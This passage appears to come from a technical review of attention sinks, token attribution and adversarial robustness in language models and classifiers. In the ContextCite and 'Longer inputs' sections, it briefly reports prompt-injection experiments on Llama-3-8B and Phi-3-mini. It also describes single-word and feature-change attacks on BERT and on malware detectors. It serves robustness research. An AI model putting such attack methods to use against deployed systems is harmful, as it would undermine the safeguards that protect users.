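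This doesn't prove that sinks in real language models arise for the same reason. A more direct test is to give each head another way of doing nothing. Qiu and colleagues multiplied the output of each head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the vector x at the current position:

gated output = sigmoid(xW) × output

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and W contains learned numbers. The table shows how different gates affect models with 15 billion parameters.

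| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gates on the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Gates that never go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has a gate that can shut it off in response to the current token. Gates that always let at least half of the output through leave the sink almost intact. This is strong evidence that sinks mostly serve to switch heads off. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, input-dependent gates similarly reduced the sink ratio from 46.0 to 4.5 per cent.

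*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) did not find this effect in models with about a million parameters, which may be too small to show it. But changing only the training objective removed almost all of the attention sink from one of the models.

Barbero and colleagues offer a second explanation, that sinks keep information from mixing too much. Every attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors could become hard to tell apart. They derived an upper bound on how much one token can affect another position. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two and add up the results. If a sink takes 70 per cent of the weight in each of three successive layers, the other tokens share the remaining 30 per cent. A path that moves between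 ordinary tokens in all three layers then has at most about 3 per cent (0.3³) of the strength it could have had.

The researchers changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the model. The change spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text. An attention sink like this marker may therefore weaken attacks that replace a few words, but the experiment measured changes in the model's internal vectors, not its answers.

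If this explanation is right, models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks, and Barbero and colleagues report that their own training runs confirm this. The results from Sun and colleagues fit the prediction less well. Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens hardly changed the sink ratio. The ratio fell from 46.0 to 13.0 per cent when only predictions from position 1,024 onwards counted in training, and to 1.2 per cent when only those from position 2,048 onwards did. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

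A third explanation is that training a softmax tends to concentrate attention even when the task doesn't require it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that replaced the softmax with sigmoid attention, where the weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. This result fits both the first and third explanations, which could both be true of the same model.

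### Large weights and small contributions

Attention weights describe only how a head mixes the value vectors. A token with a large weight can still contribute little if its value vector is short or points in a different direction from the output.

*Contribution Weights* combines these factors in one number. Let a_ij be the attention weight that position i gives to token j, v_j the token's value vector after the head's final linear step, and o_i the output. The contribution weight is

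c_ij = a_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

The contributions add up to one, but a token's contribution is negative if its value vector points away from the output.

Suppose value vectors have one coordinate, and an attention head gives weights of 0.7 to the first token, 0.2 to "superb" and 0.1 to "film". If their values are −0.1, 5 and 0.7, the output is −0.07 + 1.00 + 0.07 = 1. The first token gets 70 per cent of the attention but contributes −7 per cent of the output, while "superb" contributes 100 per cent.

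The main version of the measure uses the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so a head that adds little to that output counts for little. The paper tested it on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, with school math problems and educational web pages. Contribution weights predicted the effect of removing tokens better than attention weights did, even when the attention weights were adjusted for the length of the value vectors.

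In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token accounted for 70.8 per cent of the attention but only 14.2 per cent of the contribution. The paper lists the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the rows may be a copying error. The 1-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with 63.2 per cent of the attention and 24.3 per cent of the contribution.

Attention weights explained only 8 per cent of the variation in the first token's contribution, compared with 45 per cent for other tokens. For those other tokens, attention multiplied by the cosine explained 83 per cent. Attention weights are therefore an especially poor measure of the importance of the first token, which receives most of the attention.

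The model relies on the sink even though the sink's contribution is small. When the researchers shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, LLaMA became steadily worse at predicting text. They suggest that the sink cancels noise. The value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in roughly similar directions, so many small attention weights can add up to noise in that shared direction. The sink's value vector points slightly the other way, with an average cosine of about −0.2, and offsets some of that noise.

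### How many tokens share a head's attention

Leaving out the first token raises LLaMA-8B's average attention entropy from 1.21 to 2.61. Converting these figures to effective numbers of tokens requires the base of the logarithm, which the paper's formula doesn't specify. In machine learning, "log" usually means the natural logarithm, and a rough check supports that reading. If every head gave the first token exactly 70.8 per cent of its attention, an entropy of 2.61 among the other tokens would imply a total of about 1.37 with natural logarithms and 1.63 with base 2. The reported 1.21 is closer to 1.37, and differences between heads could account for the remaining gap.

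With natural logarithms, the effective number of tokens is 3.4 if the first token is included and 13.6 if it is excluded. Base 2 would give 2.3 and 6.1. The table uses natural logarithms and includes the two measures that account for value vectors.

| Measure | Entropy, all tokens | Effective number | Entropy, without first token | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.61 | 13.6 |
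| Attention × length of value vector | 2.30 | 10.0 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| Contribution (absolute values) | 1.79 | 6.0 | 2.27 | 9.7 |

When the first token is excluded, contributions are more concentrated than attention. Nearly all of the difference comes from the direction of the value vectors, since accounting for their length reduces the effective number of tokens only from 13.6 to 13.2. A head often spreads small weights over many tokens whose value vectors are nearly perpendicular to the output. These tokens raise the attention entropy but contribute little, so tokens whose vectors point along the output make up a larger share of the contributions.

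The comparison reverses when the first token, the attention sink, is included. Attention then looks more concentrated than contribution, because the sink receives most of the attention but contributes little. So whether value vectors make a profile more or less concentrated depends on whether the sink is included.

Gated models have less of this problem, but attending less to the first token doesn't necessarily make their attention more even. As *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a gate changes how strongly each head contributes but leaves the softmax unchanged, so any attention the first token loses must go to other tokens. In the final layer of Qiu and colleagues' model, the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens.

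### Attention in long contexts

The softmax makes it harder to concentrate attention on one token as a text gets longer, much as it makes copies of an instruction share attention. If one token's raw score is 10 points above every other token's, it gets about 96 per cent of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only about 2 per cent among a million. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that attention over the whole text must eventually spread out, because a model's vocabulary limits how far apart the raw scores can be.

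Sparse attention avoids some of this spreading by letting each position attend only to a selected subset of tokens. A simple version, the sliding window, keeps only the most recent tokens. Rizwan and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model with a sliding window failed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the window. When four initial tokens were kept permanently available as a sink, the model could continue a text fluently without most of the distant words. This result doesn't show how few tokens a model needs to answer a question about a long document, where the relevant fact may lie outside the window. Barbero and colleagues say that the trade-offs of sparse attention are not yet well understood.

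Gates also seem to help with long texts. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and extended them to 128,000. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary one scored 31.7. Before the extension, the two scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5), so the sink seems to do little harm at lengths the model was trained on.

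Some recent models use softmax attention in a minority of their layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, uses gated softmax attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 summarise the earlier text in a fixed-size state, so they have no softmax weights from which to calculate entropy. The model's technical report includes test scores but no measurements of attention sinks.

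### How training concentrates attention

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, asked whether attention would become concentrated even if the task didn't require it. They studied a simplified head with p tokens, which they call the value-softmax model. Its output is

β = Σ_i s_i v_i

The weights s_i are the softmax of raw scores a_i. Training adjusts the raw scores and the value vectors v_i directly, whereas a real transformer computes both from the tokens. Many equally weighted tokens or a single token can produce the same output, so the task itself doesn't favour either.

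Let β* be the direction that represents the correct answer, and let u_i be the dot product of v_i and β*, which measures how strongly token i supports that answer. With logistic loss, the usual loss for training a classifier with two categories, the rates of change during training are

du_i/dt = γ ‖β*‖² s_i

da_i/dt = γ s_i (u_i − ū)

Here ū is the weighted average of the u_i, and γ is a positive number that shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The first equation gives more support to tokens that already have more weight. The second raises the score of any token with above-average support and lowers the others, so each effect strengthens the other.

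Suppose two tokens start with equal weights, but the first has support of 1.2 and the second has 0.8. The average support is 1.0, so the first token's score rises and the second's falls. Both tokens gain support at the same rate at first, but the first gains it faster once it has more weight. The second token never catches up, even though it would have been just as useful.

Varre and colleagues proved that the tokens keep their original order and that the gaps in support grow throughout training. They also proved a bound on the weight of every other token j relative to the leading token, 0:

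s_j / s_0 ≤ 1 / (1 + (δ/p) ∫γ dt)

Here δ is the smallest initial gap in support between any two tokens. With logistic loss, γ shrinks so slowly that the integral grows to infinity. In the limit, the attention distribution is one-hot, with all the weight on the leading token. But the integral grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a model gets close to this limit in a realistic training run.

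The effect is weaker with squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between the output and a fixed target. The error then shrinks exponentially, and the integral of γ stays finite. Training still favours the leading token, but it stops before the others lose all their weight. Problems that take longer to learn lead to more concentrated attention, because the scores have more time to move apart. Sigmoid attention doesn't show this effect, since it scores each token separately instead of comparing it with an average.

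These results rest on the simplifying assumptions that the model has one fixed target and that the gradient points along it throughout training. Experiments suggest that some concentration remains when the gradient condition fails. If the target output is the same at several positions, the theory predicts that they will all concentrate their attention on the same token, which would be an attention sink.

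To see whether the pattern appears in real language models, Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained with matching settings and computing power. One used softmax attention and the other used unnormalised sigmoid attention. Varre and colleagues measured the share of each head's total weight that went to its top token across 1,000 text samples. The softmax model's heads were clearly more concentrated. But the top token could be the attention sink, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference involves words that affect the answer.

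### Concentrated heads in a less concentrated model

Varre and colleagues also tested whether concentrated attention makes a classifier easier to fool. They divided a small vocabulary into four groups and built short sequences, each using tokens from only one group. The classifier had to identify the group. Any single token was enough to do this, so the others in the sequence were redundant.

After training, the researchers took two sequences from different groups and found the token in each that received the most attention. They replaced the top token of one sequence with the top token of the other and checked whether the label changed. All the other tokens still supported the original label.

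With one layer and one head, this single replacement easily flipped the softmax classifier's decisions. This is probably because a token's raw score in a one-layer model without position information doesn't depend on the rest of the sequence, so a token that received most of the attention in its original sequence is likely to receive most of it in the new one too. Training had produced a classifier that depended on one token, even though about ten equally good ones were available.

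The effect gradually disappeared as the researchers added heads and layers. Each head still concentrated its attention, but different heads concentrated on different tokens. If four heads attend to four different tokens, replacing one token changes one head's contribution, and the other three still support the original label.

A model can spread its attention across many tokens even when each of its heads concentrates on only a few. If ten heads each put all their weight on a different token, every head has an effective number of 1, but their averaged weights have an effective number of 10. The entropy of the averaged weights can never be lower than the average entropy of the heads. The figures of 3.4 and 13.6 tokens for LLaMA-8B are typical values for single heads, so the number of tokens that influence the model's answer could be much larger.

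It could also be smaller, because some heads influence the answer more than others, and several may attend to the same important word. The classifiers in the replacement test had at most two layers and four heads per layer, while large language models have hundreds or thousands of heads. The test also replaced only one token at a time, so an attacker who can change several might still defeat a classifier whose heads attend to different tokens.

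## How influence on the output is distributed across tokens

A model's attention heads may concentrate on the same few words or on different ones, and attention weights alone don't show how many words the output depends on. A more direct test is to remove part of the input, run the model again and see how much the output changes.

### Removing sentences from a document

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used this test to trace language models' statements back to the documents in the prompt. Its main experiments remove whole sentences, so they can't distinguish a sentence with one decisive word from one in which every word matters.

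The method deletes each sentence with a probability of one half and calculates how likely the model would be to produce its original statement from the rest. It repeats this between 32 and 256 times with new random selections, then fits a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

Here p is the probability of the statement, b is a constant, v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and w_i is the sentence's importance score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. It is accurate with few runs only if most sentences have little influence. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences seemed to account for most of the response, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

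To check that few sentences matter, the researchers also removed sentences one at a time and counted how many removals changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. They tested Llama-3-8B on 1,000 news articles, which average about 32 sentences, and 1,000 Wikipedia articles, which average about 103. They report that the count was often small, even when the text had many sentences.

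A factor of two is a low threshold, because a statement's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a statement of 20 tokens, a fall of about 3.4 per cent in each token's probability is enough. Sentences below the threshold therefore have little effect when removed alone. But the count can miss a fact that appears in two sentences. Random removal detects such pairs better because it deletes both sentences in a quarter of the runs.

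A few sentences can also be enough for a good answer. Llama-3-8B's answers improved on two sets of questions when Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring parts of the text and asked again. For one set, HotpotQA, they kept every short document that contained a high-scoring sentence, so the model saw more than the top sentences.

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, which can spread importance across several sentences. For a question about which artist had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, the four highest-scoring sentences scored 1.82, 1.79, 1.71 and 1.46, so no single sentence stood out. At the other extreme, an attacker's planted instruction can determine the whole response. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the planted instruction had the highest score of anything in the text.

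A newer experiment, in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, gave Llama-3.2-1B 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. Removing that passage lowered the probability of the model's response more than removing any other. This result is unsurprising, and the experiment, which the researchers call "extremely minimal", used only one prompt.

### Single tokens in language models

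Experiments that remove single tokens need something to put in their place. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares importance measures on LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models by replacing selected tokens' vectors with zeros, then repeats the comparison with padding tokens, which normally fill empty space. It avoids beginning- and end-of-text markers because these can act as attention sinks. With padding tokens, the paper's own measures were best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the replacement.

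Shilpika and colleagues calculated a score for every token in seven prompts on eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Most tokens with scores near zero were ones the model could predict from the rest of the prompt. This helps explain why removing one token often has little effect, since the remaining words already contain most of its information. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models, had more tokens that were hard to predict but still made no difference to the response, which the researchers interpret as a sign of poor training.

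Other tokens had a large effect, and not always because of their meaning. One prompt gave a short text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B split the label into "Pass" and "age" and gave a muddled response that began "1997?". When the researchers replaced "age", which carried no information about Cassini, with "entence", the model answered clearly, "The answer is 1997", even though the label now read "Passentence".

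A token's effect can also vary with the prompt. In examples from Rauba and colleagues, a model's legal advice depended mainly on the alleged crime in one case, but was sensitive to the person's name in another.

Although these studies show that single tokens can matter, a few prompts can't show how many tokens usually do. One theoretical result bears on this question. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* fades each token out gradually and assumes that the model's response is "stable" as this happens. Let g_i be the rate at which the output score changes as token i begins to fade. The stability assumption then implies that

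Σ_i g_i² ≤ c²

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. At most c²/ε² tokens can therefore have a rate of ε or more. If c is 1, for example, at most 100 tokens can have a rate of 0.1 or more, whether the prompt contains a thousand tokens or a million. The average influence of a token has to shrink as the prompt grows.

A function has low sensitivity when changing one token rarely changes its output. The stability assumption assumes something similar. The paper's experiment on the 12-passage prompt was consistent with this assumption when the passage with the answer was excluded, but it didn't test whether c stays the same in longer prompts. The bound also covers only the effect of starting to fade a token, and deleting the token completely could have a larger effect.

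### How few words can be enough

Removing all but the most important words tests whether those words are sufficient for the model to give the same answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction, which removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats until the answer is about to change. To find shorter inputs, they used beam search to try several of the least important words at each step.

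They tested networks that predate the widespread use of transformers. The tasks were answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and answering questions about a picture (VQA). For SQuAD and VQA they shortened only the question, and for SNLI only the second sentence. They left the rest of the input intact.

| Task | Words left | Words left after further training | Accuracy before and after further training |
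|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.4% → 78.0% |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.7% → 85.7% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.6% → 61.5% |

On average, about two words were enough to preserve the model's answer, often with little loss of confidence. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 78 to 91 per cent. People's score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they were given the shortened questions.

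This result does not show that the model relied on the word "did" in the original question. Feng and colleagues attribute such results to overconfidence, because the networks had not been trained to be unsure about questions that make no sense. When they trained the networks to be uncertain about shortened inputs, the number of words needed rose on all three tasks, and more than doubled on SQuAD, while accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The size of the smallest sufficient set can therefore depend as much on how a model handles strange inputs as on how it handles normal ones.

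Input reduction also showed that removing one unimportant word can sharply change the importance of another. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, one such removal changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of inputs that is enough for a model to make the same decision. The paper finds these subsets by removing inputs one at a time, and tests the method on networks for text, images and genetic data. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studies convolutional networks, an older design for images. The networks still made confident predictions on small photographs with 95 per cent of each image masked, although people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining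 pixels. On the larger ImageNet photographs, pixels near the border were sufficient.

The rest of a photograph might contain many other sets of pixels that work equally well. In experiments, combining several networks or randomly hiding inputs during training reduced the problem.

### How often one changed word flips a classifier

Successful attacks on text give another kind of evidence that influence is concentrated in a few tokens. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) measured what share of successful attacks on BERT changed only one word. The last column below multiplies this share by each attack's success rate to give the proportion of texts that the attack flipped with one word.

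| Texts | Attack | Success rate | Successes that changed one word | Texts flipped with one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11% |
| AG News | BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 7% |
| AG News | CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 33% |
| AG News | SP-Attack | 82.7% | 100% | 83% |
| Short film reviews | TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 36% |
| Short film reviews | BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 28% |
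| Short film reviews | CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 60% |
| Short film reviews | SP-Attack | 93.5% | 100% | 94% |

SP-Attack is the researchers' own attack, which always changes exactly one word. It begins by looking for words that can flip many different texts. The researchers define the flip capability of a word w as

κ(w) = share of correctly classified texts that w can flip by replacing some word

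Testing every word at every position would take too long, so the search uses gradients to estimate which replacements are likely to work and tests those first. SP-Attack then takes the 50 words with the highest flip capability, tries them at different positions in a new text, and favours successful versions that read naturally and stay close to the original meaning.

Xu and colleagues found that 95 per cent of the words in the vocabulary could each flip the classification of at least 6.5 per cent of the texts, if the new text didn't have to make sense or keep its meaning. They define a classifier's robustness ρ as one minus the average over the vocabulary of κ(w), the share of texts that a word w can flip, so a higher ρ means the classifier is less sensitive to single words. Extra training on texts with one word changed raised ρ by about 14 per cent on two classifiers.

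Replacing a word removes its contribution to the model's decision, but it can also add strong evidence for the wrong label. For instance, inserting "online" into different business articles repeatedly made BERT classify them as technology news. SP-Attack's 94 per cent success rate therefore doesn't mean that 94 per cent of the original decisions depended on one word.

The earlier ten-word profile B shows how this works. Each word contributed 1, and the decision held as long as the score was at least 3. An attacker who can only cancel contributions has to change eight words. But replacing one word with a new word that contributes −7 lowers the score from 10 to 2, because the original word's contribution of 1 is also lost. Spreading importance evenly across the original text does not protect against a single new word with such a large effect.

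Limiting the attacker to synonyms makes single-word flips much rarer. In Yang and colleagues' exhaustive test, no single synonym swap changed the classification of 80 per cent of short film reviews, though some of the difference may be due to the experimental set-up. Both results are for BERT, and they don't show how often changing one word can flip a modern large language model's output.

### Images with most of their patches missing

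Image transformers can classify an image correctly even when much of it is missing. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches and blacked out some at random. With half of the patches missing, a transformer called DeiT-S was right about 70 per cent of the time. ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size, was right only 0.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With 90 per cent of the patches missing, the larger DeiT-B was right 37 per cent of the time.

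The difference between the two designs may partly reflect their training, since developers usually train image transformers on heavily altered pictures. But the transformer's internal vectors also changed much less than the other model's when patches were missing. Naseer and colleagues compared the final vector for each full image with the vector for the same image missing half its patches. The correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet50. The transformer's later layers attended to the patches still visible.

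Random removal is a mild test, because it rarely removes all the patches that matter most. The researchers therefore also removed the patches that another model identified as having the most information about the main object. They report that the transformers were again much more robust than the convolutional network.

More recent models combine an image encoder with a large language model. Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, randomly removed image tokens from two of these, Molmo and Llama 3.2, and asked about pictures that contained between 1 and 200 simple shapes. The effect depended heavily on the question:

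- Questions about which colours and shapes appeared were still easy for the models after they had lost 99 per cent of the image tokens.
- For the most common colour or shape, performance was still decent after the loss of 90 per cent.
- Counting accuracy fell by half when half of the tokens were missing, and was close to zero when three-quarters were missing.

Unlike the patches in the older experiment, these image tokens come from an encoder that has already mixed information from the whole picture before the researchers remove any. A surviving token may therefore contain information about missing parts of the image, which explains how 1 per cent of the tokens can be enough to name the colours.

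Hannan and colleagues trained small networks to predict the number of objects from individual tokens in Molmo, and found that nearly every token contained enough information to do this. Yet Molmo couldn't count well with half of its tokens missing. The researchers suggest that the model learns to look for the count in particular tokens, even though the same information is available in others.

### Prompts with words removed

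Prompt compression makes language models cheaper to use by removing less important tokens from the prompt. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the prompt could be removed for five language models on different tasks. A small BERT model scored the tokens by importance, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 80, 60 or 50 per cent in their original order. For comparison, they also tried keeping random tokens or the lowest-scoring ones instead.

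The table shows accuracy for o3-mini on sentiment and maths, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on commonsense questions. The scores come from GlobEnc, a method that combines attention weights with the lengths of the vectors.

| Tokens removed | Sentiment | Commonsense questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 88.0% | 96.1% |
| Lowest-scoring fifth | 95.6% | 87.9% | 72.4% |
| Random fifth | 95.1% | 85.0% | 37.3% |
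| Highest-scoring fifth | 91.4% | 76.4% | 4.0% |
| Lowest-scoring half | 93.2% | 82.7% | 33.2% |
| Random half | 88.6% | 71.3% | 5.8% |
| Highest-scoring half | 62.6% | 62.5% | 1.4% |

On sentiment, o3-mini's accuracy dropped only slightly when any fifth of the tokens was removed, even the highest-scoring fifth. Many texts must therefore contain more evidence than the model needs. The model was almost as accurate with only the highest-scoring half of the tokens as with the whole text, but its accuracy with only the lowest-scoring half was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The evidence seems to be repeated mostly among the higher-scoring tokens.

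Accuracy on the commonsense questions may partly reflect what the models already knew. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that the models could have seen the test questions during training, but they also mention other explanations, such as general knowledge and clues in the answer options. They can't tell these explanations apart without testing new questions.

The results also depend on which method scores the tokens. When DecompX chose the tokens, o3-mini's accuracy on sentiment was 64.1 per cent with the highest-scoring half, compared with 69.6 per cent with the lowest-scoring half and 89.3 per cent with a random half. Both methods calculate scores on the small BERT model, and the researchers didn't check whether the scores match the effect of removing tokens from the larger models' input.

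Better choices of which tokens to remove can also preserve more accuracy on maths. When a competing method, LLMLingua-2, removed a fifth of the tokens, o3-mini's accuracy was 92.0 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent when GlobEnc removed the same share. The model can do without some words in a maths problem, but accuracy fell to 53 per cent when LLMLingua-2 removed half the tokens.

### Sufficient but not necessary

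Redundancy can explain both why two words can be enough for a prediction and why a model can lose half its input without changing its prediction. Suppose a review contains ten words that are each sufficient for a positive label. Input reduction would shrink the review to one word, which makes the decision look highly concentrated, even though every word has a deletion score of zero.

Random removal would also have little effect. If r is the share of tokens that remain and k is the number of sufficient words, the probability that at least one survives is approximately

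1 − (1 − r)^k

If a text contains ten words that are each sufficient to produce the model's output, the chance that at least one of them remains is 99.9 per cent when a random half of the text is missing, and still 65 per cent when 90 per cent is missing.

By contrast, some tasks need several tokens at once. If k tokens are all necessary and a fraction r of the tokens is kept at random, the probability that all k survive is about r^k. This formula fits the maths results surprisingly well. With k = 4 and the model's normal accuracy of 96.1 per cent, it predicts 39 per cent accuracy when 80 per cent of the tokens remain, 12 per cent when 60 per cent remain and 6 per cent when half remain. The actual figures were 37.3, 10.3 and 5.8 per cent. A second set of random deletions gave similar results at the first two levels (38.1 and 11.4 per cent) but only 1.1 per cent when half the tokens remained.

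The fit shows how a maths problem can depend on only a few tokens and still be very fragile, but it doesn't prove that a typical problem depends on exactly four. Problems differ in how many numbers they contain, and a model can sometimes guess a missing word. Each of the important tokens in a maths problem seems to be necessary, whereas the important words in a sentiment task can often replace one another.

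Raiyan and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on an upper limit for the damage from deleting a set D of q tokens:

damage ≤ C Σ_{i in D} s_i + (γ/2) q(q − 1)

The first term adds up the importance scores s_i of the deleted tokens, multiplied by a constant C. The second accounts for interactions between tokens, where γ is the most by which the effect of deleting two tokens together can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Deleting q tokens involves q(q − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 tokens and 780 for 40. The researchers argue that sentiment depends mainly on the first term, while in maths the second term grows quickly and dominates.

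Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't measure C or γ for any task. If a maths problem has four necessary tokens, deleting any one of them causes the full loss, so a combined effect isn't needed to explain the result. Poor scores could then account for much of the loss by leading the method to delete necessary tokens. The much better result with LLMLingua-2 fits that explanation.

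### Longer inputs

For questions about a single fact, more of the text may not matter in a longer document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported small numbers of influential sentences in both news articles and Wikipedia articles, which were about three times as long. Longer documents can repeat a fact, though, as the ones that Yuan and colleagues tested did.

A short meaningless string also seems less able to control the response when the input is long. Cohen-Wang and colleagues placed a 20-character string in the middle of Wikipedia articles and optimised it to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. Only about 2 per cent of 1,000 attempts succeeded. They attribute the low success rate to the length of the articles and to the position of the string, which attackers normally put at the end of a prompt.

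Raiyan and colleagues tested compression on fairly short prompts, not on long conversations, collections of retrieved documents or the lengthy instructions that AI agents receive. Their finding that a fifth of the tokens is often dispensable may not apply to these longer inputs. They also warn that compression could remove a negation or a safety instruction.

How influence is distributed across the reasoning a model writes before it answers is less clear. o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking both reason this way, but the researchers removed tokens only from the prompt. A model could create redundancy by copying the key numbers into its reasoning, but a long chain of steps could also add more tokens that are all necessary. The accuracy figures don't separate these effects.

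## Whether models with more even importance are harder to attack

The ten-word examples suggest that a decision spread evenly over many words takes more changes to flip, if the margin stays the same. Designers of spam and malware filters worked with this idea more than ten years before the first transformer. Their experiments are still among the most direct tests of it, because in a simple filter the importance of each input is a number that training can control.

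### Even weights in spam and malware filters

Many filters are linear. They turn an email or an app into a long list of features, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent, and calculate

f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i + b

Here w_i is the weight of feature i and b is a constant. The filter flags the item if the result is zero or more. If a single word has a very large weight, a spammer can get past the filter by misspelling that word.

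In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) advised against giving too much weight to any single feature, because features can disappear when an attacker removes them, a sensor fails, or the data change over time. It was already common to add a penalty during training that spreads the weight more evenly. Globerson and Roweis considered this too generic and developed a method specifically for deleted features.

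Kolcz and Teo followed with a feature-weighting method, presented at a 2009 conference on email and spam. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, describe this and similar methods as heuristics. The methods' designers expected even weights to force an attacker to change more features, but had only an intuitive argument for this.

### Putting a cap on every weight

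Demontis and colleagues gave a mathematical argument and tested it on Drebin, a malware detector for Android. Drebin uses a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, and its features include the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. An attacker can usually add features without breaking the malware, such as by requesting an extra permission or inserting code that never runs. Removing features is harder because the malware may need them to work.

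In a linear classifier, changing feature i moves the score by exactly |w_i|, whatever else the attacker changes. A ranking attack is therefore the best possible attack. Starting with the largest weights, it adds absent features with negative weights and removes present ones with positive weights. If the attacker changes K features and turns x into x′, the average fall in the score per change has an upper limit:

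(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (1/K) × (|w_(1)| + … + |w_(K)|) ≤ max_j |w_j|

Here w_(1) is the largest weight in absolute value, w_(2) the next largest, and so on. Suppose an app has a score of 4.8. To bring the score below zero, the attacker needs at least two changes if the largest weight is 2.5, and at least ten if it is 0.5.

The researchers' classifier, Sec-SVM (for "secure SVM"), trains like an ordinary SVM, except that every weight has to stay between a lower and an upper limit. When the limits are tight, many weights end up exactly at one of them, which makes the weights more even.

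The researchers compared the Sec-SVM with an ordinary SVM and with an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. The largest weights were about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the average and 0.5 in the Sec-SVM. They then simulated an attacker who knew all the weights, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless apps. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60 per cent after two changes per app, while the Sec-SVM's took fifteen changes to fall that far. The paper calls this a roughly tenfold improvement, but these figures give 7.5 times.

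The loss in ordinary detection was small. Without an attack, the averaged SVMs caught the most malware, over 96 per cent, and the other two caught slightly less.

The researchers changed the weights and kept the training data and features the same, so this is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. But evenness may not explain the whole improvement, because the largest weight fell by a factor of five while the number of changes rose by a factor of 7.5. One likely reason is that the Sec-SVM limited the weights of features typical of harmless apps more tightly than those of features typical of malware. Adding harmless-looking features therefore achieved little, and the attack mostly removed suspicious ones instead, which is harder to do in a working app.

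The researchers also chose the limits partly by how well the detector withstood simulated attacks. They did not tune the ordinary SVM this way, so the comparison somewhat favours the Sec-SVM.

The size of the weights matters only relative to the score. Multiplying every weight and the constant b by the same positive number changes the largest weight but no decisions. If a cap halved both the largest weight and the score of every malicious app, the attacker would need as many changes as before. The Sec-SVM worked because the scores of malicious apps remained high relative to the largest weight. This is another form of the rule that evenness protects a decision only when the margin is wide.

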